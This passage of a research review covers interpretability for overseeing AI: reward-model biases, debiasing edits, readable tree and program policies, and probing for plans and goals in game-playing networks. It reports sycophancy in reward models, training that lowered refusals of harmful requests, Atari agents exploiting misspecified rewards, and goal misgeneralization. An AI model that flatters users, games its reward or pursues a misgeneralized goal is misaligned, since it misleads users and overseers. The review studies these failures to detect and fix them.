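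The ten rankings all correlated positively but differed a good deal. Models with similar positions on a public leaderboard ranked tokens similarly, and sharing a base model (the language model a developer starts from) made their rankings even more alike. A follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), uses controlled training runs to trace value biases in reward models to their base models. Some of what a reward model rewards therefore comes from its base model rather than from people's choices.

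Two other patterns have little to do with quality. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. After the team controlled for how positive or negative each word is, this still held in two of the ten models when the prompt asked for the "best" thing, five for the "greatest" and eight for the "worst". Some tokens also scored well on both the "best" and "worst" prompts, so the scores for "worst" weren't simply the reverse of those for "best".

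Movva, Milli and colleagues object in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026) that it is unclear how these results extend to realistic prompts. Christian and colleagues found similar biases in longer sequences, but they built those sequences by automated search, so this finding doesn't settle the question.

### Biases that survive better training

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used more ordinary questions, most with known answers. They looked for both known and new biases in four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa.

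The older model favoured long answers, as expected. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, were biased against long answers instead. On school mathematics problems, they scored a wrong answer above a correct one more often when the correct answer was wordy. All five models scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were hedged. When the correct answer began with an expression of doubt, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The order of the options also affected every model's scores.

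Fein and colleagues then tried to remove these biases from the finished networks. To find a direction for hedging, they average the final activations for hedged answers, subtract the average for direct ones, and scale the result to length 1. Call it $p$. Since the score is $w \cdot h + b$, deleting $p$ from the activation changes the score by a known amount:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r - (p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$$

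This substantially reduced the biases for length and hedging, and the position bias in three models. Average accuracy on a general benchmark fell by at most 0.8 percentage points, from 70.1% to 69.3%. In a test closer to real use, where the reward model picks the best of 64 answers to each prompt, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04.

The same edit can help one reward model and harm another. Fein and colleagues removed directions for stated confidence, then checked whether the reward models still rewarded confidence when the answer was right. The correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model but fell from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. A weaker edit avoided the damage.

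The fix worked poorly on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models sided with the user in 24% to 63% of cases. A Skywork model newer than the one Nadaf tested did so in 31%, which is a reason not to rely on Nadaf's two sycophancy pairs. Deleting the agreement direction made the models side less often with users who were right, or had other drawbacks. Rewards also correlated weakly with how much an answer resembled the writing of particular language models, and Fein and colleagues also class this bias as resistant to the fix.

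### Reading the choices instead

A reward model's training data is easier to read than its weights, but there may be hundreds of thousands of pairs of outputs. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) compresses the pairs into a short list of principles. A language model proposes rules that would explain the choice in each pair, such as "select the more polite output". The method merges similar rules, counts how often each one agrees with the original choices, and keeps the best. To test the list, another model uses it to judge unseen pairs.

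In one test, Findeis and colleagues reversed every label in a set of human choices, so that the extracted principles had to describe preferences most language models would reject. With 324 pairs to learn from, a model that followed the principles matched 61% of the held-out labels, compared with 34% without them. In a smaller version, GPT-4o could follow the reversed principles, but GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same list, so the score depends on the model using the principles as well as on the principles themselves. Findeis and colleagues also acknowledge that compressing the choices into principles loses information and that a different list might explain the same choices.

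Movva and colleagues convert each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites such lists as combinations of a few recurring features, describes each difference using about 4 features out of 32. A language model names the features, and a regression estimates how each one affects which answer is chosen when length is held constant.

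Across seven datasets, these features captured on average 67% of a conventional reward model's improvement over guessing. In one dataset, 60.4% of annotators' written explanations matched at least one feature active for the pair being explained, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

The most worrying finding came from LMArena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. Refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, and in the examples, voters chose unsafe answers over proper refusals. To correct this, Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where chance is 25%, with no loss of overall performance.

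A feature's name can still suggest the wrong cause. In another dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points. The annotators were mostly centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggest that they marked responses down for mentioning the topic because it was irrelevant to the prompts. A reward model trained on those choices might penalise the topic even where it is relevant.

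### Predicting and changing what training teaches

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested whether this sort of reading predicts how a language model will change. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. The model's probabilities, relative to those it started with, serve as the reward.

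Before training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a public preference dataset, the team used a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations to find features that were more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones. They used these features to predict how training would change the model's answers. Predictions about features across the whole dataset accounted for 90% of the variation in those changes, and predictions tied to particular kinds of prompt accounted for 58%. The analysis had also flagged examples that reward compliance with unsafe requests, and the model refused fewer harmful requests after training.

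One remedy subtracts the unwanted feature from the reward, $r' = r - \lambda s$, where $s$ measures how strongly an answer shows the feature and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Flipping the sign encourages a feature instead, and Bhalla and colleagues did this to strengthen refusals of harmful requests. Of the methods they tried, adjusting the reward worked most consistently across models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and it kept much of the accuracy gained from DPO.

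Narrower behaviours were harder to target. Most attempts to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, also reduced others, such as tables and emoji. The team also tried to prevent four behaviours that appeared only with certain prompts, including flattery in physics discussions and invented links to sensitive resources. The best intervention reduced all four on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant.

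### Which biases training amplifies

A reward model can have a bias that never reaches the language model trained on it. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy $\pi_0$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model agrees with a mistaken user in 20% of its answers, every such answer scores 0.5 more than every other answer, and $\beta = 0.5$. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e$, about 2.7, and the rate rises to 40%. A behaviour with the same advantage that starts at one answer in a million would rise to fewer than three in a million. By this reasoning, a reward model's absurd score for a fragment of code matters little if the language model almost never answers with one.

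Real scores vary within each group of answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the covariance between agreeing with the user and the learned reward, measured across the starting model's own answers. To a first approximation, sycophancy rises if the agreeing answers score higher on average. Such gaps were common in the experiments and shifted behaviour in every configuration tested.

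Bhalla and colleagues saw a weaker effect with DPO. Their starting model was already highly sycophantic, Dolci contained few clearly sycophantic examples outside physics, and training changed the general rate of sycophancy only slightly. Fein and colleagues did not test whether language models pick up the biases they measured. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how a systematic shift in raters' judgements could pass through the reward model into the policy, but it leaves open how large this bias is in real systems, and no one has measured the full path.

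### Biases missing from the list

Any list of features may be incomplete. The features that Movva and colleagues extracted leave about a third of the reward model's predictive gain unexplained, and the earlier method of extracting principles missed LMArena's preference against refusals. A repair based on such a list has the same gaps. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for five biases chosen in advance, including length, bold text and exclamation marks, and acknowledges that the correction may not generalise to others.

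*RewardExplainer* (2026) proposes explanations for a reward model's preferences, without relying on a fixed list of biases, and keeps those that pass counterfactual tests. From 50 pairs of answers, it produced six candidate biases, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Training on data built from these candidates improved three reward models on two tests of bias. Fifty pairs can reveal common faults but would probably miss a fault that appears once in a thousand answers.

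These repairs also face the problem that Gaebler and colleagues raised for rubrics. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects training pressure towards others. The overcorrection for length is a mild example, and a test for excessive length would have missed it because it went in the opposite direction.

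## Policies written as rules, trees or programs

A trained agent acts according to its policy, and for some tasks a person can read that policy directly. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) trained a decision tree to drive a car out of a valley. The car's engine is too weak to climb straight out, so the car has to rock back and forth to gain speed. The tree's main rule is to accelerate left when the velocity is negative and right when it is positive.

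A policy can also be a short program. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, give one for a version of the same task with three actions. The program computes a score for each action from the car's position $p$ and velocity $v$, then takes the action with the highest score:

| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Push left | $0.969p - 30.830v + 0.575$ |
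| Do nothing | $-0.205p + 22.592v - 0.63$ |
| Push right | $-0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054$ |

At $p = -0.5$ and $v = 0.03$, the scores are −0.83, 0.15 and 0.68, so the car pushes right. At the same position with $v = -0.03$, they are 1.02, −1.21 and 0.19, so it pushes left. In both states the program does what the tree's main rule would, but a reader has to work through the arithmetic to see it. Logical rules, a third form, usually refer to objects, as in "if an enemy is close and on the left, move right".

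Researchers get policies written as rules, trees or programs either by training a neural network and copying it into one of these forms (distillation), or by training the readable policy directly.

### Copying a network into a tree

The standard distillation method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. It starts from a trained network and repeats five steps:

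1. Let the current tree play several games. In the first round, the network plays instead.
2. For every state reached, record the action the network would take there.
3. Add these pairs of states and actions to those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from the whole collection, choosing each state with probability proportional to $w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$, where $V$ and $Q$ are the network's values.
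5. Fit a new decision tree to that training set.

After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps the best tree.

A decision tree trained to copy a neural network has to act for itself during training, because its mistakes lead to states that the network would never reach, and it needs to learn what to do there. Kohler and colleagues found that copying only from the network's own runs worked worse on simple control tasks and simulated robots.

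The weight $w(s)$ is the difference between the Q-values of the best and worst actions in state $s$. If the Q-values are 10 and 9.9 in one state and 10 and 2 in another, the weights are 0.1 and 8. The second state then appears 80 times as often in the tree's training data, so training favors branches that choose the right action there.

Bastani and colleagues use a small example to show why agreement with the expert network is a poor target for a student policy. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The best prize is through a side door near the left end, and a prize almost as good is at the right end. The expert walks left and takes the door. A student that always walks left misses the door and gets nothing, while one that always walks right gets nearly the full prize. A fidelity score would still rank the first student higher, because it agrees with the expert at every step but one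 and the second disagrees almost everywhere.

| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simulated running robot (half-cheetah) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the highest possible. Without the weights, the Atari Pong tree needed 7,967 nodes to play perfectly. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are still larger than they need to be for their performance.

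Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer could check, whether or not a person could read them. They used a simplified Pong with known equations of motion, in which a wall replaces the opponent. They turned the claim "the ball always comes back up" into a formula made of linear inequalities and had a solver look for an exception. The solver found that a ball starting close to the screen's edge can make the paddle jitter from side to side and miss. From that case, the team saw that the tree was taking a clearly bad action in one region, and they added a single test at the top of the tree to override it. The solver then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses.

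The original network did not make this mistake, although nobody could rule out others. An overseer who had kept the network and used the tree to explain it would have blamed the network for a fault it did not have. If the tree replaces the network, a mismatch between them can at most reduce performance, because the tree is now the policy.

### Training the tree itself

Training a tree by trial and error is hard because the usual algorithms adjust each parameter a little in the direction that improves the result. A test such as "is the velocity above 1.0?" gives only yes or no, and adjusting the threshold slightly usually doesn't change the answer.

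SYMPOL, the method of Marton and colleagues, computes each test as

$$\text{test} = \text{round}\big(\sigma(x - \tau)\big)$$

where $x$ is the feature, $\tau$ the threshold and $\sigma$ the same S-shaped function as in the preference formula. With $x = 1.2$ and $\tau = 1.0$, $\sigma(0.2)$ is 0.55, which rounds to 1, or yes. The agent acts on the rounded value. When the training algorithm works out how to adjust $\tau$, it ignores the rounding and uses the smooth curve underneath. SYMPOL uses the same trick to choose which feature each node tests, so the policy is an ordinary decision tree at every moment of training.

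A neural network still estimates values during training, but the finished agent doesn't need it. Training a tree policy is less stable than training a network policy, since changing a test near the top of the tree can redirect every state below it. SYMPOL compensates by collecting more experience before each update as training goes on.

Marton and colleagues compared each policy's reward before and after it was converted into a readable tree. They report Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two average rewards divided by the typical spread. A value above 0.8 counts as a large difference.

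| Policy | Cohen's d | Pole balancing | Lunar lander | Pendulum | Average nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYMPOL | −0.019 | 500 | −57 | −323 | 50.5 |
| Distilled tree, depth 5 | 3.449 | 446 | −197 | −1,251 | 60.3 |
| Distilled tree, depth 8 | 2.527 | 476 | −150 | −854 | 291.6 |
| Soft tree, hardened after training | 3.126 | 128 | −221 | −1,343 | 16.5 |
| Neural network | 0.306 | 500 | 241 | −191 | – |

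(A soft tree blends its branches and mixes several features in each test, which makes it easy to train and hard to read. Higher scores are better in all three tasks.)

SYMPOL's near-zero loss is almost guaranteed, because it has no conversion step that could cause one. The large losses of the other trees are more informative, but they depend on how small the tree has to be. VIPER matched its network on Atari Pong with a tree of 769 nodes, far more than these trees had. The distilled trees here also came from a simplified VIPER without the weights, though Marton and colleagues report that full VIPER did about as well on small trees.

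SYMPOL avoids conversion loss but doesn't always match a neural network. On the lunar lander, it scored −57 and the network 241. Marton and colleagues concede that trees may not suit tasks governed by physics, where the right action depends on smooth combinations of quantities. On grid worlds, where a square either contains lava or doesn't, SYMPOL did as well as the network or better, scoring 0.953 to the network's 0.760 in one of them.

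Researchers have also trained programs and logical rules without copying a neural network. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that such methods need either carefully designed building blocks or a language model to explain the result.

### What a readable Pong player was looking at

A tree is only as readable as its inputs. A test such as "Is pixel 4,017 brighter than 0.3?" is clear but doesn't explain the agent's decision. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces successive concept bottleneck agents (SCoBots), which play Atari games and make decisions in three stages.

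The first stage turns the screen into a list of objects with properties such as type, position and colour. The second applies fixed functions to those objects to compute relations, such as the vertical distance between two of them or the speed of one. The third uses these relations to choose an action. A small neural network learns this step by reinforcement learning, and VIPER then distils the network into a decision tree. In a skiing game, for example, the tree steers right when the skier's horizontal distance to the left flag is more than 15 pixels.

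On Pong, the team gave the agent every object and relation and read the resulting tree. In the state they show, the agent chose its move from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the enemy's, and largely ignored the ball. This works because the enemy paddle follows the ball up and down with a short delay. Over 100,000 frames, the heights of the enemy paddle and the ball were 99.6% correlated. The ball also flickers, so the paddle may be the more reliable cue.

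Delfosse and colleagues then ran the same agents, without retraining, on a version of Pong where the enemy plays as usual but is invisible. The SCoBots fell to the level of random play, as did ordinary deep agents, which learn from the screen images.

Heat maps of the deep agents' important inputs had not revealed the problem. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of an agent that aims past its opponent. The maps correctly showed that the opponent's paddle mattered, but they can't show whether an agent uses it to aim past the opponent or to locate the ball.

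The drop is weaker evidence about the deep agents than about the tree. A network that has never seen Pong without an enemy might fail only because the picture is unfamiliar. Delfosse and colleagues also used a version without this problem, in which the enemy stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. They cite both versions as reasons to doubt the maps.

The researchers fixed the fault by removing the enemy from the list of objects and training again. The new agents could play with the enemy visible or invisible. On ordinary Pong they averaged 17.5 points, compared with 17.2 before the fix, so the score alone would not have revealed the fault.

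VIPER's original Pong tree could not have exposed a reliance on the enemy paddle either, because its inputs described the ball and the player's own paddle but not the enemy's. If the network that Bastani and colleagues copied relied on the enemy paddle, as later networks seem to have done, the tree would still have appeared to follow the ball and would still have had a perfect score.

### Kangaroo, where the reward was at fault

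In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. An agent can earn more points by staying on the bottom floor and punching the monkeys. The unguided SCoBots did this and averaged 2,777 points, close to the human score of 3,035, without completing the level. Delfosse and colleagues illustrate the behaviour with the tree's decisions.

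Here the policy was a good response to a misspecified reward. The readable policy was less essential than on Pong, since anyone watching the game could have seen that the kangaroo never climbs, but it did help with the repair. Because the agent already had named objects, the team could use them to write an extra reward for moving left on some floors and right on the others, with a smaller reward for going up. The retrained agents completed the level and averaged 4,050 points.

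Rewards written this way can go wrong too. In the skiing game, the team first added a reward based on the distance to the two flags of the next gate. The skier learned to stop between them, so the team had to add a reward for speed.

### A wall-follower in a grid world

Marton and colleagues found a similar problem by reading a SYMPOL tree. In a grid world called DistShift, the agent must get past lava to reach a goal. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The agent sees the squares near it, and each node of the tree tests whether a particular one of those squares contains a particular object.

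The agent solved the task consistently, but its tree only made it keep an empty square on the left, which meant following the wall, and avoid stepping into lava. It hadn't learned to recognise the goal or find a way around the lava. Marton and colleagues therefore predicted that it would fail if the layout changed, and tested it on grids with the goal and lava in random places. The agent got stuck, and policies that nobody could read had the same fault.

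The team then retrained SYMPOL on randomised grids. With the new tree, the agent avoided lava and walls, walked into the goal when the goal was in view, and solved the grids.

This is good evidence that a small tree can reveal goal misgeneralization before a test does, but weaker evidence that overseers would find such faults in practice. DistShift was designed to test for this kind of failure, and the people who read the tree had invented the method. Delfosse and colleagues were also reading their own agent on Pong. Neither experiment tested whether an outsider could find the fault by reading a tree.

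### Who supplies the concepts

People chose the objects and relations that SCoBots use, and their choice affects what a tree can show and how large it grows. Removing the relations hurt the tree-based agents on six of nine games but noticeably hurt the neural versions on only one. A neural network can calculate a distance from two positions, but a tree that tests one number at a time cannot subtract. To determine whether the ball is above the paddle, the tree needs a long series of tests, such as whether the ball is above 50, whether the paddle is below 50, and whether the ball is above 60. Some concepts are missing altogether. Delfosse and colleagues point out, for example, that a list of objects does not describe the maze in MsPacman.

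The list of objects was also almost perfect, because the software read it from the game's memory. SCoBots did at least as well as deep agents on all nine games, but the deep agents had to work from pixels. When Delfosse and colleagues added errors, with a 5% chance of missing an object and a few pixels of noise in object positions, performance dropped noticeably only on Kangaroo. They ran this test only on the neural versions, not on the trees.

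Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, replaced the game's memory with a detector that learned to find objects without labelled examples. They distilled the policy into if–then rules that vote on the action. The scores below are for the best configuration of each kind:

| Policy and source of objects | Pong (maximum 21) | Boxing (maximum 100) |
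|---|---|---|
| Neural network, game memory | 19.0 | 97.0 |
| Rules, game memory | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Neural network, learned detector | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules, learned detector | 14.4 | 51.8 |

On Boxing, the detector hurt performance much more than the switch to rules did. In the skiing game, it misidentified many trees as the player, and the team didn't train an agent for that game.

In a newer approach, a model that handles both images and text chooses the concepts. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives such a model some screenshots and a short description of the game. For a skiing game, the model proposed the positions of the next gate, the nearest tree and the skier, plus the skier's horizontal speed. It then wrote code to measure them, and a tree policy trained on these measurements matched the performance of networks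 that learn from images. A person no longer has to list the concepts, but the model's list may be incomplete, and an overseer has to check the generated code as well as the tree.

### When a symbol does not mean what its label says

A policy can have correct rules and still mislead its reader if the symbols in those rules are wrong. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes one cause, called a reasoning shortcut, using a self-driving car as an example.

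A self-driving car might use a network to label camera images with the symbols "pedestrian" and "red light", and a fixed rule that stops the car if either symbol applies. If training checks only whether the car was right to stop or go, the network can learn to apply "red light" to pedestrians as well as to red lights. The car would still stop and go correctly every time, so neither its accuracy nor the rule would reveal the mistake.

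Suppose the designers reuse the network with a new rule that lets the car proceed in an emergency if there is no pedestrian. If someone steps into the road during an emergency, the network outputs "red light" but not "pedestrian", and the car drives on. Even before the new rule, the explanation for stopping for a person would have been "red light".

Formal proofs have the same weakness. A solver can prove that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is on, but this doesn't show that "pedestrian" is on whenever a pedestrian is present. Marconato and colleagues review several remedies. The most direct is to label the concepts in the training data, but this is expensive, and they regard finding a cheap and effective remedy as an open problem.

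The shortcut arises when training checks only the final answer and doesn't fix what each symbol means. The Atari experiments that read objects from the game's memory avoid it because the game supplies the label "enemy", but a robot or a car has no such memory to read.

### How readable, and at what size

"Readable" can mean that a person can follow a single decision or that they can understand the whole policy. A balanced tree with 769 nodes reaches any decision in about nine tests, which a patient person can trace, but understanding all 769 nodes together is harder. The 9,757 nodes in the running robot's policy would fill nearly 200 pages at 50 to a page. Grandien and colleagues say their own rule sets are hard to interpret because there are too many rules, the conditions are long, and several rules with conflicting actions can apply at once.

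Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues complained in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the field had long lacked an agreed way to measure how hard a policy is to understand. Their 2025 paper proposes two measurements that need no human readers. The time a policy takes to choose an action stands in for the effort of following one decision, and its size in bytes stands in for the effort of reading the whole policy. To make the comparison fair, the method first rewrites every policy as plain Python with each operation written out, like the car program above.

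Kohler and colleagues applied this to about 40,000 distilled policies: trees, trees whose tests combine several features, linear formulas and small neural networks. The rankings broadly agreed with earlier studies of human readers. No type of policy gave the best trade-off between readability and reward on every task. Trees tended to score highest on Atari games with object inputs, and small neural networks on simple control tasks. Some of the more readable policies earned more reward than less readable ones. But on the robot tasks and the Atari games, the distilled policies performed worse on average than the networks they copied. Only about 400 of the 40,000 policies were for Atari.

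These measurements capture the work of computing an answer but not whether the reader learns anything from it. A tree that uses "distance to the ghost" would score nearly the same if that variable were labelled "feature 11".

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) distils Atari agents into trees. In its study, people see moments from the games together with the readable policy and predict which action the agent would take. But the policy's inputs are 16 unnamed numbers computed by a neural network. In a game like MsPacman, a reader could follow every branch of a tree correctly without knowing whether the agent was running from a ghost or chasing a pellet. *ReShap* also uses a language model to describe the trees in words, so the reader again depends on an explanation that may be plausible without being faithful. A more useful study for overseers would plant a fault in a policy and measure how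 many readers find it.

The case for readable policies is strongest where a few meaningful measurements already describe the situation. In the pole-balancing task, Bastani and colleagues used a solver to prove, in 1.5 seconds, that a three-node tree keeps the pole up for the first ten steps under a linear approximation of the physics, so this result doesn't depend on trusting an explanation. As inputs get richer, the network that turns pixels into symbols handles more of the computation, and the readable part covers less of what could go wrong. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, lists images and text among the inputs that tree-based models still struggle with. Language-model agents read and write text, and none of these experiments tried to turn such an agent's policy into a tree.

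## Finding plans and goals inside game-playing networks

Even when a policy has to remain a neural network, researchers can search it for recognisable representations, such as those of the route an agent is about to take or the place it is heading for. Most of this work uses games, because their rules make it fairly clear what would count as a plan or a goal.

### What a probe can establish

Suppose a network keeps a list of numbers, $g$, for each square of a game board, and researchers want to know whether the list encodes what the agent will do on that square later. They record many games and label every square with what the agent went on to do there, such as "left" or "never". They then train a linear probe, which has one weight vector $w_k$ for each label $k$ and picks the label with the highest score, $w_k \cdot g$. Training adjusts only these vectors, not the game-playing network, so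 that the picks match the labels as often as possible.

A probe can score well even if the network stores no plan, because the probe may work out the answer from the layout of the board. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of probe on the raw board and compare the scores. A probe can also read information that the network never uses. Besides deleting the information, researchers can test for this by adding the probe's own vector to the list and watching what the agent does:

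$$g' = g + w_k$$

Suppose the network's activation vector is $g = (1, 0.5)$, and the probe's vectors are $(1, 0)$ for "left" and $(0, 1)$ for "never". The scores are 1 and 0.5, so the probe outputs "left". Adding the vector for "never" to $g$ gives $(1, 1.5)$, which changes the output to "never". If the network's later layers use only the first number, the agent will still go left, because the change that altered the probe's output has no effect on the agent's choice.

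### Routes stored in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets. It can't pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent with model-free training that plays on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. Its network, a type called DRC, has three layers, each with a list of 32 numbers for every square. The network runs through its layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick.

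The team probed for two concepts: the direction from which the agent would next step onto a square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Either could also be "never". Each probe had only 160 weights and used only a single square's list, yet the probes did far better than ones trained on the raw board. Their readings, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

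The routes grew over successive ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with several growing at once. In some levels, a longer route replaced an obvious but blocked one. When the team made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the probes' readings became steadily more accurate. Accuracy was measured as agreement with what the agent later did, so it would also rise if the agent were settling on a bad plan. But the extra time also helped the agent solve more levels, and this benefit appeared at about the same point in training as the readable routes.

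To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long way to the solution. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level the long way. For comparison, they repeated the test with random vectors of similar size.

| Route edited | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
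|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's | From probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | From probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors diverted the agent surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between sets. The edits to the agent's own route are still convincing, but the evidence for the box's route is weaker in the first layer, where the probe vectors worked only about 25 percentage points more often than random ones.

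### How the network builds a route

These experiments show that the agent uses its stored routes, but not how the network computes them. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the method in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* by examining the weights of another DRC network. They often didn't need probes. A channel is the map formed by taking the number at the same position in each square's list, and 59 of the network's 96 channels hold pieces of route. In a "box right" channel, a high value on a square means that the agent will push a box right from there.

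The network builds a route in four steps:

1. It marks the squares next to boxes and targets with short pieces of path.
2. Small blocks of weights, called kernels, extend each piece by a square at a time. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue.
3. Walls put negative values into the channels. The same kernels carry these values back along a blocked path and erase it, which lets another path take over.
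4. Where two directions compete on one square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.

Erasing what the 59 path channels had carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing what the other 37 channels had carried over cut it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain this difference, since erasing a random 37 of them still cut the share by 41.3%.

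The team also tested the third step by making the negative values at the wall positive in one level with a dead end. The network then planned a route straight through the wall. They also used their account to fix a failure on boards much larger than those used in training, where routes faded before they connected. After they multiplied the relevant weights by 1.2, the network could solve a zig-zag level up to 25 squares wide, instead of 15.

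Taufeeque and colleagues compared edits to the channels with edits based on probes as ways to change the agent's next move in ordinary levels. The channel edits did slightly better for box movements (86.3% against 82.5%) and much better for agent movements (53.2% against 20.7%). They attribute the difference to the probes also putting weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore be accurate and partly causal but still be a poor guide to where to edit.

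The account doesn't explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly can change the chosen route. Four other DRC networks trained from different random starts developed similar channels and kernels, but a different type of network might plan differently.

Networks might also differ in how they spread their planning over time. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applies similar probes to Sokoban networks with two and four layers of computation per step. At first, the plan decoded from the deeper network was more complete, but the shallower network caught up over the next few moves and solved nearly as many levels. An overseer who probed the shallower network only before its first move would miss part of the plan.

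### The maze network and its competing goals

The best-known search for a goal inside a network began with an agent that had learned the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers trained agents to reach cheese that was always in or near the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, an agent often ignored it and went to the corner.

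In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these networks, which had been trained with the cheese anywhere in the top right five-by-five area. They collected about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, including the distance from the split to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach it. Straight-line distance mattered even when the paths were the same length, so cheese that was close but behind a wall still attracted the agent.

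About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the location of the cheese. The team replaced the values in these channels with values from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, but in only 11% if it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's location.

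The network has 32,768 values at that point, and setting one of them, in a single channel, to a high number often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. The edit sometimes failed, especially when the target was far from the path to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing all 11 channels did, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the team hadn't found.

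The team then made a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with it. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the agent avoid the corner. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the corner vector produced both effects. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

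Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so the edit may have changed where the network represents the cheese as being without changing its tendency to seek cheese. If so, the 11 channels belong to the agent's model of the maze, and the goal lies in how later layers turn a location into a move. The experiments do not show whether the edits changed the agent's goal or its model of the maze. The agent's behaviour had already revealed the misgeneralization before the team looked inside the network.

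More recent work treats a goal as a set of preferences with different strengths. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Most trained on one object and then on another. The researchers placed each agent in mazes with two objects, often in combinations it had never seen, and recorded which it reached first. They modelled these choices by giving each object a score and applying the Bradley-Terry formula used for reward models. Scores fitted to some pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the other pairs. An agent can therefore have several learned attractions and still rank objects fairly consistently.

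Shape usually influenced the rankings more than colour did. Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second, even for features that the second stage never rewarded. An overseer who read only the most recent reward would miss these earlier preferences. This evidence is entirely behavioural and doesn't show where a network stores its preferences.

### A correct plan that loses

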